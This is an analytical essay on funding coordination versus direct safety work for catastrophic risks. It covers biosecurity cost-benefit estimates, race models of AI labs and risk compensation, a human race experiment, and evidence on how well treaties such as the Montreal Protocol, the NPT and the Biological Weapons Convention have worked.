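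A catastrophe of this size would kill at least five in every nine people, so cutting its probability by 0.1 percentage points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest value used by the US Department of Transportation, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the whole benefit arrives after ten years and discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. This is well above the cost, and with less cautious assumptions the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

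The least certain step is the estimate that the package would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking readers to imagine many possible versions of the coming decade and accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This is a judgement, and they think a cut of 0.5 points is more likely. On their most cautious assumptions, a $400 billion package would not be worth its cost if it cut the risk by less than about 0.06 points.

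If they are right, the case for coordination is weaker in two ways. A funder might reduce more risk by persuading one government to act in its own interest than by trying to get many governments to agree. National measures can also leave less risk for an agreement to reduce. In one of Shulman and Thornley's examples, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. If safer research around the world halved the first probability, the risk would fall by half a percentage point. But if a detection network had already halved the second, safer research would lower the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point.

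Their package also includes international measures, such as a larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention, more diplomacy with Russia and China, and efforts to bring the nuclear test ban into force. Biological defences account for more than nine-tenths of the projected cost. The diplomatic measures account for little of it because they are cheap, so their share of the cost is a poor guide to their importance.

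The argument also stops applying when too much of the benefit goes to other countries. Fewer than 4% of the lives the package would save are American. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 points. It costs more than the $646 billion it is worth to the United States, but a coalition that split the bill would find it worthwhile. If people's willingness to pay for safety rises in proportion to their income, and Americans receive about a quarter of the world's income, the same cut would be worth roughly $2.6 trillion to the world. An agreement to share costs would therefore matter most for measures that cost between $646 billion and $2.6 trillion. Smaller countries would need an agreement even for much less expensive measures. A country with a tenth of American income would value the cut at about $65 billion, so it would never pay for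 the $400 billion package by itself.

Sharing the cost only helps if money can buy the protection. The United States could pay for every measure on the list and still be exposed to a careless laboratory abroad. Governments also may not do what the analysis recommends. Shulman and Thornley note that politicians have little incentive to campaign for measures against risks that voters rarely think about, and smallpox eradication faced much the same difficulty.

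### The dispute over AI and engineered pandemics

The forum contributor who made the 1-in-20 estimate classed both AI and engineered pandemics as weakest-link risks. A pathogen released in any country could spread to every other, and making one will probably become easier for groups with little money or training. With AI, losing control of a superintelligent system once might be enough to cause a catastrophe, so the developer who cares least about safety might determine what happens to everyone.

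The same contributor conceded that a strong enough defence would change this. A device that could produce a vaccine against any virus within seconds would make most pandemics nearly harmless, whoever started them. A developer far ahead of its rivals might build a safe superintelligence first and use it to stop unsafe projects. Protection would then depend on the single best effort, which would strengthen the case for technical research.

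Most real cases probably lie between the extremes of weakest-link and best-shot goods. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes, 2007) treats these as the ends of a range that also contains "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods. A weaker-link good depends most on the smallest efforts, but larger efforts also contribute.

Engineered pandemics combine both kinds. Let q be the chance that a given laboratory starts an outbreak, and let b be the share of outbreaks that a shared defence stops. If the laboratories are independent, the overall risk is:

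[1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ)] × (1 − b)

Suppose nine careful laboratories each have a 1% chance of starting an outbreak, and a tenth, careless one has a 10% chance. Without any defence, the chance of at least one outbreak is 17.8%. Making one careful laboratory perfectly safe lowers it only to 17.0%, while bringing the careless laboratory up to the others' standard lowers it to 9.6%. A defence that stopped 46% of outbreaks would do equally well, and one that stopped 90% would reduce the risk to 1.8%.

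The classification therefore depends on how good the defence can be. Designing a vaccine or a detector is close to a best-shot good, because one successful team is enough, but delivering it isn't, because people in a country without working clinics stay exposed. Anomaly reports Barrett's suggestion that a stable community of states is a public good, because failed states can be the weak links in an effort that needs everyone. If a government can't supervise its laboratories, persuading more governments to sign a biosecurity agreement would do little to fix that, but helping it improve its supervision might.

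Extinction is also less of a weakest-link risk than mass death is. A pandemic can kill people wherever protection is poor, but it can cause extinction only if protection fails nearly everywhere. Shulman and Thornley discuss refuges where even a fairly small group could survive and later rebuild. They calculate that if Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for such projects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them. A refuge is a best-shot good for human survival, although it would save very few of the people alive at the time.

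The best-shot view of AI requires more to go right. The leading developer would have to make its own system safe, stay far enough ahead of the others, and be able and willing to stop them. Shulman and Thornley also point to a winner's curse, in which the developers who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to release a dangerous system. This makes it risky to assume the first to succeed will be careful.

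Calling AI risk a weakest-link problem may make cooperation sound too easy. In a weakest-link problem, every country wants to match the others, and none gains by doing less. But an AI developer that skips precautions may gain money or military power while the rest of the world bears most of the danger. That is closer to nuclear testing than to smallpox eradication, so the remedy is an agreement on restraint rather than help for whoever is furthest behind.

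Safety research could still reduce how much restraint the world needs. A method for making AI systems safe is a best-shot good in the sense that one laboratory can discover it and publish it for everyone, but each developer then has to use it. Even a developer with little interest in safety may adopt a method that has almost no drawbacks. If the method makes a system slower to build or less capable, the least careful developer will probably leave it out unless somebody can force them to use it.

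## When competition cancels safety work

Even a developer that adopts every available safety method may respond by moving faster, which restores some of the danger. How much of the safety gain remains depends on why developers were taking risks and how much fear of a catastrophe was restraining them.

Suppose three firms are worth $100 billion each, and one of them could release a product a month early. This would earn it $2 billion but add a 1% chance of a catastrophe that destroys all three firms. The expected loss is $1 billion for that firm and $3 billion for the three together. As with nuclear testing, the firm goes ahead because it expects to gain more than it loses. If all three do the same, each gains $2 billion and loses an expected $3 billion.

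The outcome is even worse if the $2 billion comes from rivals' customers. When all three firms release early, none gains customers and each loses $3 billion. So rivals who share a danger take more risk than they would choose together, partly because each bears only some of the harm it causes and partly because each wants to get ahead.

### A race that rewards cutting corners

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

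A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If all n teams choose the same level of safety, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. In return it accepts an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance when:

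s = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety (s = 1). Otherwise they settle at a level where no team gains by changing its own level alone, even though all could do better together. The winner depends only on the differences between scores, so if every team raised s to 1, each would keep the same chance of winning and there would be no risk of disaster.

With μ set at 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster:

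| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk, and having fewer teams usually does too. Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows how capable it or its rivals are. A team that knows it is weak takes more risk to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

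The result about information depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck, so that a better score improves a state's odds of winning but doesn't guarantee victory. States compete less when they learn they are far apart and harder when they learn they are close. On balance, races in this model are safer when states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, unless small leads almost always decide the race. An agreement to share information about progress could therefore make a race either safer or more dangerous.

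Their historical example is the first atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and he urged the US government to allow time for more calculations. The government pressed on, partly because it was unsure how much progress Germany had made. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

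### Cheaper precautions and safety nets

Outside research is easy to add to the simplest version of the race model. Suppose researchers halve the speed a team loses for each unit of safety, so that its score becomes c − s/2. The same balancing then leads teams to choose twice as much safety. For two bitter rivals, the risk falls from 50% to zero, and for five it falls from 80% to 60%. Halving enmity would have the same effect, so in this model a funder could choose between diplomacy and technical research on cost alone.

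Other kinds of research do worse. Suppose researchers build a safety net that stops a fifth of disasters, however careless the winning team was. If two bitter rivals kept the same precautions, the risk would fall from 50% to 40%. But cutting a precaution now adds less danger, so each team cuts more of them. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the risk rises to 60%. The net reduces the risk only if it stops more than half of all disasters, and at that point neither team takes any precautions.

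Neither extension is in the original paper, and real developers are unlikely to adjust so precisely. But the examples show that safety research can fail to reduce risk even if it works as intended.

### Risk compensation with a single developer

The safety net fails because of risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safety measure has made each risky act less dangerous. The best-known claim about it comes from the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Many later studies found little or no such effect, although the evidence for it in American stock-car racing is strong.

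Trammell, in *Notes on Risk Compensation*, shows that the effect doesn't require a rival. A single developer chooses how capable an AI system to deploy, or how widely. Call this C, and let S be the amount of safety work that other people have already done. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. The developer's payoff is C + k if humanity survives and 0 if it doesn't, so k is the value the developer places on life without the system. The developer therefore maximises:

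e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

Raising C increases the payoff by a proportion 1/(C + k) per unit and reduces the chance of survival by a proportion 1/S per unit. The developer stops raising C when these proportions are equal, at C = S − k. If S is less than k, the developer doesn't deploy. If it does deploy, the chance of survival is e^−(1 − k/S).

The next table shows what happens when the amount of safety work doubles from S = 2 to S = 4.

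| Value of life without the system | Survival before | Survival after, if the developer doesn't respond | Survival after the developer responds | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = −1 (worse than catastrophe) | 22% | 47% | 29% | Partial |
| k = 0 (as bad as catastrophe) | 37% | 61% | 37% | Full |
| k = 1 (better than catastrophe) | 61% | 78% | 47% | More than full |

The last row is the most realistic about preferences, since most people would rather live without advanced AI than die. It is also the row in which safety work backfires. When k is 1 and S is below 1, the developer deploys nothing and survival is certain. More safety work makes deployment worth the risk. Aeroplanes are a similar case. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so far fewer people would die in crashes.

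Flying did eventually become very safe, and the model needs another assumption to explain why. In the table, a developer can always gain by raising C further. But if C has a ceiling, a developer who reaches it can add no more speed or capability, so all further safety work raises the chance of survival, even if earlier safety work lowered it. With k = 1 and a ceiling of 3, doubling S again from 4 to 8 raises survival from 47% to 69%.

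A commenter on the post objected that the argument applies only if safety concerns are holding developers back substantially. If developers are already going as fast as they can, safety work can't weaken their restraint, so it reduces risk as usual. Trammell largely agreed that there was little restraint in AI at the time. He expected more restraint, and therefore stronger compensation, once developers could build systems that promised enormous benefits but carried large risks.

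*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models rivalry between states and finds a similar condition. According to its public summary, making the riskiest technologies safer reduces risk less, or even increases it, when competitors are not already deploying them. In the model, if the states are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is not very capable, the state behind avoids the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the gap is small, the state behind gambles on the technology to gain an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. Helping the weaker state could therefore reduce risk in one rivalry and increase it in another.

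### Gan's model of competing AI labs

These models show the direction of the effects but reveal little about their size. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) puts illustrative numbers on both competition and compensation. It models three labs during a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab starts by using 50% of its computing power for research into more capable systems, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers.

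At those shares, the takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan takes both figures as assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Half of the danger comes from using powerful systems and half from training more powerful ones. Safety knowledge builds up month by month and reduces both. The hazard is the chance of a catastrophe in a given month if none has happened yet. A year of safety research at the starting rate cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been.

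A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys the value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. A lab that arrives a year before a rival is about 2.5 times as likely as that rival to win it.

Each lab then has to decide whether another month of delay is worth the cost. Under a common rule, all three slow down together and nobody loses ground. They accept the month if it cuts the industry's cumulative hazard (the monthly hazards added together) by at least 0.25%, which covers the cost of waiting. A lab that waits alone gets only a third of that reduction, because the other two labs keep going. It also becomes less likely to win the prize, which costs it another 2.5% of its expected payoff. It therefore refuses the month unless the reduction from everyone waiting would be at least:

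3 × (0.25% + 2.5%) = 8.25%

This is 33 times the threshold under a common rule. The gap is why the model's labs race even though each would prefer that they all slowed down.

The next table compares several changes to the starting case. Where the paper gives no takeoff length, the length shown is calculated from the paper's formula for arrival dates.

| Change | Share of computing power on capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
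|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Every lab puts 25% of its computing power into safety | 75% | 16 months | 53.6% |
| Safety research becomes twice as productive | 95% | 15 months | 44% |
| One lab almost stops capability research | 35% at the other two | 20 months at the other two | 57% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

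Raising the safety share from 5% to 25% makes each month of delay less valuable, so the labs race faster. Gan's formulas imply that the risk would have fallen to about 46%, rather than 53.6%, if the labs had kept capability research at 50%, so the faster race cancels about a quarter of the reduction in risk. When safety research becomes more productive instead, the faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction. These losses are much smaller than the full offset in Trammell's example. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not speed, to lower risk without slowing the race.

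### What the 6% depends on

The common rule's 6% looks far better than safety research's 53.6%, but reaching it requires stopping nearly all capability research and stretching an 18-month takeoff to almost six years. The cut must be this deep because computing power doubles every six months in the model, so halving the research share delays the end of the takeoff by only about four months.

If the rule may delay the takeoff by at most 12 months, the risk is 47%. If there is no rule but safety research is twice as productive, the risk is 44%. Whether coordination or direct work reduces risk more in this model therefore depends on how long an agreement lasts and how large a research breakthrough is plausible. The paper doesn't show that doubling productivity would be easier or cost less than a year's delay.

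The benefit of delay also comes entirely from safety learning. In Gan's calibration, if safety research produces no new knowledge over time, slowing down only exposes the world to dangerous systems for longer, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs. So an agreement on speed is worth much less if nobody funds safety research during the extra time. The calibration does assume, however, that half of the starting rate of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power.

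The benefit of the common rule also depends on the assumed starting risk. If that risk is 25% instead of 75%, the rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points rather than 69.

If one lab stops, the risk falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction that the common rule achieves. Most of this comes from removing one of the three sources of danger, which alone would lower the risk to about 61%. The rest comes from the other two labs slowing down somewhat because they have one fewer serious competitor. A funder who could persuade only one lab to stop would still do some good in this model, but a lab that stopped voluntarily would have a strong incentive to start again.

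Coordination can reduce risk without limiting speed directly. If the prize no longer depended on arriving early, the risk would fall to 12%, even though each lab would still ignore the harm it does to the others. If each lab instead bore the full harm from its own research but kept competing for the prize, the risk would be 33%. Labs would also slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none could then get ahead. In practice, labs would delay or omit some findings, and foreign rivals could also use what they published.

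The risk depends heavily on the number of labs. It is 53% with two labs, about the same as when three labs each put 25% of their computing power into safety, and 81% with four or five. These figures assume that adding a lab creates no danger beyond its effect on every lab's speed.

### How far to trust Gan's numbers

Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of the real risk. Gan also chose the strength of the competition for the prize so that racing labs would put 50% of their computing power into capability research, so the model isn't independent evidence that the prize drives them. If the assumed starting risk is below about 11.8%, no strength of competition reproduces the 50% share, because the labs would exceed it even without a prize. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5% to 10% for the risk, although those figures don't assume a rapid takeoff with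 little safety work.

The model also fixes how much each lab spends on safety, so labs can't respond to competition by cutting their safety budgets, as teams do in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. If labs could do this, competition might cancel more than a quarter or a third of the benefit of safety work. On the other hand, labs in the model earn nothing from serving customers during the takeoff, so they lose no revenue by moving computing power into research. In reality, that lost revenue might restrain them.

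The paper's model assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does, that foreign labs play no part, and that a lab must choose one research share and keep it. It is a new working paper by one author, who had an AI system derive the algebra and write the code, then checked the results. The paper is stronger evidence that timing and learning matter than for any particular percentage.

### An experiment with human players

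Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished the experiment. Players in each pair acted as competing companies. In each round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round.

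The player who had moved furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and the two players split the prize if they tied. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of losing it rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The incentives resemble those of a real race in that a player can gain by taking more risk than a rival, even though both do worse if both always take risks. Suppose the game lasts nine rounds, the average under its rules, and the maximum risk is 90%. Two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each, while two who always choose Unsafe expect about 7 each. But a player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who always chooses Safe wins the whole prize at a 10% risk, and so expects about 99.

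The main analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 players in 172 pairs. Players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before collecting the data that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no such difference (the effect size was −0.03 standard deviations). Players' general willingness to gamble didn't predict their choices.

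Players in the 10% group chose Unsafe more often than those in the 60% group (effect size 0.34) and the 90% group (0.32). These small to moderate differences are in the direction that risk compensation predicts, but they are far too small to cancel the benefit of lower danger. Multiplying each group's Unsafe rate by its maximum risk gives an average risk for winners of roughly 33% in the 60% group and 6.4% in the 10% group. If players in the 10% group had been no more reckless than those in the 60% group, their average risk would have been 5.6%, so their extra recklessness cancelled only about 3% of the reduction in risk. The comparison is rough because the researchers recruited the 10% group later and it contained a much higher proportion of South Africans.

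The opponent's behavior seemed to matter more. In one of the main regressions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. A different analysis, which allowed for lasting differences between pairs, found a weaker link that narrowly missed statistical significance for players who had just chosen Safe themselves.

The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed regression, players who were ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe if both players had just chosen Safe, but this result was barely statistically significant. In a simpler regression, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

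Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their findings about opponents and race position came from exploratory analysis and don't establish cause and effect. Every group also faced the same competition, so the experiment can't show that competition made people more reckless. An unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm everyone. The study gives some support to the idea that carelessness spreads between rivals, but very little to the idea that people adjust their behavior closely to the level of danger.

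### When direct work survives competition

A funder can include these effects in the break-even cut. Let g be the share of a safety gain that developers give back by taking more risk. Direct work then does better than coordination when:

d × (1 − g) > p × c / s

As before, s is the risk share. In the earlier example, safety research had to cut AI risk by 9.5% to match coordination that was certain to cut every risk by 5%. If developers give back 26% to 34% of the gain, as in Gan's model, the research would have to cut AI risk by about 13% to 14% before counting their response. If they give back the whole gain (g = 1), no amount of research is enough, and if they give back more than that (g > 1), research increases AI risk.

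Competition cancels the least of safety work's benefit when developers have no room to speed up. In Gan's model, four or five competing labs already put 95% of their computing power into capability research, the most they can. The formulas imply that doubling the productivity of safety research would lower their risk from 81% to 44%, and the labs could not offset any of that reduction by speeding up. Intense competition can therefore make safety research more valuable, although it also makes the world more dangerous.

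Competition is also less likely to cancel the benefit of safety research if the research lets developers take precautions with less loss of speed, as when that loss is halved in the race model. A method that mainly limits the damage from carelessness gives developers a reason to take fewer precautions.

Developers take time to respond to a safety improvement, so research that arrives shortly before a dangerous period may do most of its good before they adjust. Compensation does the most harm when developers overestimate how well an improvement works. Tests that reveal a system's dangers have the opposite effect, because they give its developer a reason to slow down. The commenter who objected to Trammell's argument thought that much technical safety work was valuable partly because it helps developers agree on how large the risks are.

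Even a modest agreement can protect the gains from safety research. With three racing labs in Gan's model, a rule keeping each lab's capability research at 50% of its computing power would have no effect by itself, because the labs already choose that share, and the risk would stay at 75%. But if safety research became twice as productive, the rule would stop the labs from responding by raising that share, and the risk would fall to about 32%, compared with 44% without the rule.

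## What past agreements achieved

A rule that caps capability research protects nobody unless the labs accept it and then obey it. The break-even formula puts both hurdles into p, the chance that coordination succeeds, but they are easier to estimate separately:

p = P(agreement) × P(it works, given agreement)

The historical record is a fair guide to the second part but a much poorer guide to the first, because proposals that governments drop leave few records.

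### What 224 studies found

In 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues published in PNAS the widest survey of the evidence on whether treaties work. Hoffman's summary for Democracy Without Borders, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, describes a search of 11 databases that found 24,096 records. Of these, 224 were studies that measured a treaty's effects statistically. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, a co-author explained that only about 82 of those studies gave enough detail for the team to combine their results. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

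The studies measured different things, such as trade and child labour. To compare their results, the team converted each one into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of how uncertain the estimate is). A large Z-statistic means that the effect is hard to explain by chance, but even a tiny effect can produce one if the sample is huge.

In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect. The Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an association with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that they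 will face few consequences for breaking them.

Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design choice that seemed to help. Enforcement here means a specific penalty, such as a fine or expulsion, that a court, committee or other authority could impose. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Treaties also seemed to do better when fewer countries negotiated them, perhaps because large groups weaken the text until every country can accept it. Effects were largest in studies that measured them from signing, much smaller in those that measured from ratification, and absent in those that measured from when the treaty came into force.

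Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that "no measurable effect" can mean either that a treaty failed or that nobody has studied it well. The survey also left out treaties between two countries, such as the American and Russian agreements on nuclear weapons. But a worldwide treaty with reporting duties and no penalties has several of the features associated with poor results.

### States choose which treaties to join

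Countries choose which treaties to join, so none of these studies could be randomized. The governments most likely to join a treaty are those that already plan to do what it requires, so members may behave better than non-members even if the treaty changes nothing.

Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, tested how serious this problem is. They took 94 statistical analyses from 16 published studies on subjects with little or no connection to trade, such as torture and literacy, and added a variable to each for whether a country belonged to the World Trade Organization or its predecessor. Membership should have looked significant in about 10% of the analyses by chance, but it looked significant in 34%. The usual statistical corrections didn't solve the problem. When they repeated the exercise with a treaty on trade in endangered species, joining it appeared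 to cut the probability of political instability by 43%.

This weakens the one encouraging result in the meta-analysis. Two of the largest benefits it recorded were less child labour and easier migration among members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the World Trade Organization's predecessor. Those are just the sort of distant outcomes for which Chaudoin and colleagues would expect false positives. The poor results in other areas are harder to explain away, because selection usually makes treaties look better than they are. (Human rights treaties may be an exception, if bad governments sign them for show.)

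Simmons and Hopkins (2005) argue in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can attract governments already inclined to comply and still keep them complying later, when they might prefer to stop. Evidence that a treaty attracts such governments therefore doesn't show that it is useless, though this selection makes its influence hard to measure. Individual cases help because they show what governments wanted to do and what stopped them.

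### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the most successful environmental treaty. It first required members to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that destroy the ozone layer and were used in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments later strengthened it to ban CFCs. Every member of the United Nations has ratified it. The world has eliminated about 99% of the ozone-destroying substances it covers, and scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover by about 2066.

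Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed not to trade in CFCs, or in products containing them, with countries that stayed out, so joining became more attractive as membership grew. For example, a country that would save $10 million a year by staying out, but would lose $1 million a year in trade with each member, does better to join once there are more than ten members. From the early 1990s, a fund also paid poorer countries' costs of switching to substitutes. Those costs were affordable because chemical companies, including DuPont, the largest producer, could develop substitutes and sell them at a profit.

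The Montreal Protocol may not deserve all the credit for the fall in CFC emissions. Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good*, argued that countries would have made most of the early cuts anyway. That explanation is less plausible for the later ban, which applied to many countries that had shown little interest in ozone depletion.

The treaty has also survived a serious breach. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, were rising, although governments had declared almost no production. Researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and by 2019 global emissions were falling again.

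### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, all members except five recognised nuclear powers give up the right to nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there would be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today, but it is unclear how much the treaty contributed to this.

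Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, estimated how likely each country was to ratify the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in each year, then compared members with similar non-members. They put the annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members, which is 83% lower. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, considers this the most credible estimate so far. But a government that secretly wants a bomb has reason to look like one that doesn't, so the comparison can't fully correct for countries joining because they already didn't want one. If this selection accounted for half the gap, the treaty would still cut the annual probability by about 41%.

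Six of the 13 quantitative studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed linked the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with less proliferation. The other seven found mixed results or no significant link. Few countries have ever built nuclear weapons, so reclassifying one or two programmes can change a study's conclusion.

Inspectors raise the chance of catching a cheat, and other states decide on the punishment. This has worked unevenly under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* recounts that coalition forces in Iraq in 1991 found a secret programme that inspectors had missed, with a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, when 25 would be enough for a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency then began checking for undeclared sites too, and its reports later exposed much of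 Iran's nuclear work, which led to sanctions. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty and then tested a bomb in 2006. No other country has left, and Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the United Nations doesn't recognise the withdrawal as legitimate.

### The Biological Weapons Convention and the Baruch Plan

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 without inspectors. A member that suspected another could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government helped draft the convention, then secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged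 only in 1992 that the military was responsible.

The United States gave up its germ weapons, but President Nixon renounced them in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme who later defected, said he had believed the Americans were still running a programme too. Inspections might have helped by exposing the Soviet programme and removing one of the excuses for it. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

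Under the Baruch Plan, which the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed in June 1946, an international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, with free access for inspectors and punishments that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. The Soviet Union also objected to losing its veto in a body where the Americans could usually count on a majority. Negotiations had effectively failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

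On paper, the Baruch Plan was far stronger than the Biological Weapons Convention, but it would have required the Soviet Union to stop its bomb project while the United States still had a monopoly on nuclear weapons. The convention required much less, and both countries signed it.

### American and Russian warheads

In the mid-1980s the United States and the Soviet Union had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads between them. The United States and Russia now have roughly 4,000 each, of which about 1,700 are deployed on long-range missiles and bombers, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). Their combined total has fallen by more than 85%.

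Treaties account for a good part of the reduction in nuclear arsenals. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated a class of weapons, and a series of agreements starting in 1991 limited long-range ones. But the Cold War was also ending, so the American and Soviet governments had less use for huge arsenals. In 1991 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through parallel announcements, without a treaty.

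New START, the last of these treaties, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, though both sides said they were still observing the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). China, whose arsenal had grown from 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, refused.

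When the treaty expired, the Kremlin said both sides wanted to start talks as soon as possible. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant quoted a source as saying that there was no dialogue (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Talks had still not begun in late September, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026). In November Trump, Putin and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, 2026), but this was far short of a limit on warheads.

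### Chemical firms and nuclear operators

Companies sometimes regulate themselves after a disaster threatens their whole industry. American chemical companies adopted the Responsible Care programme in 1988, four years after a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety, but for the first decade or so their trade association required no outside audits and expelled nobody for breaking them.

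*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, reduced their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that the programme raised members' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar non-member plants. Their companion study found that it greatly reduced accidents. The difference may be because an explosion hurts the company that causes it, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

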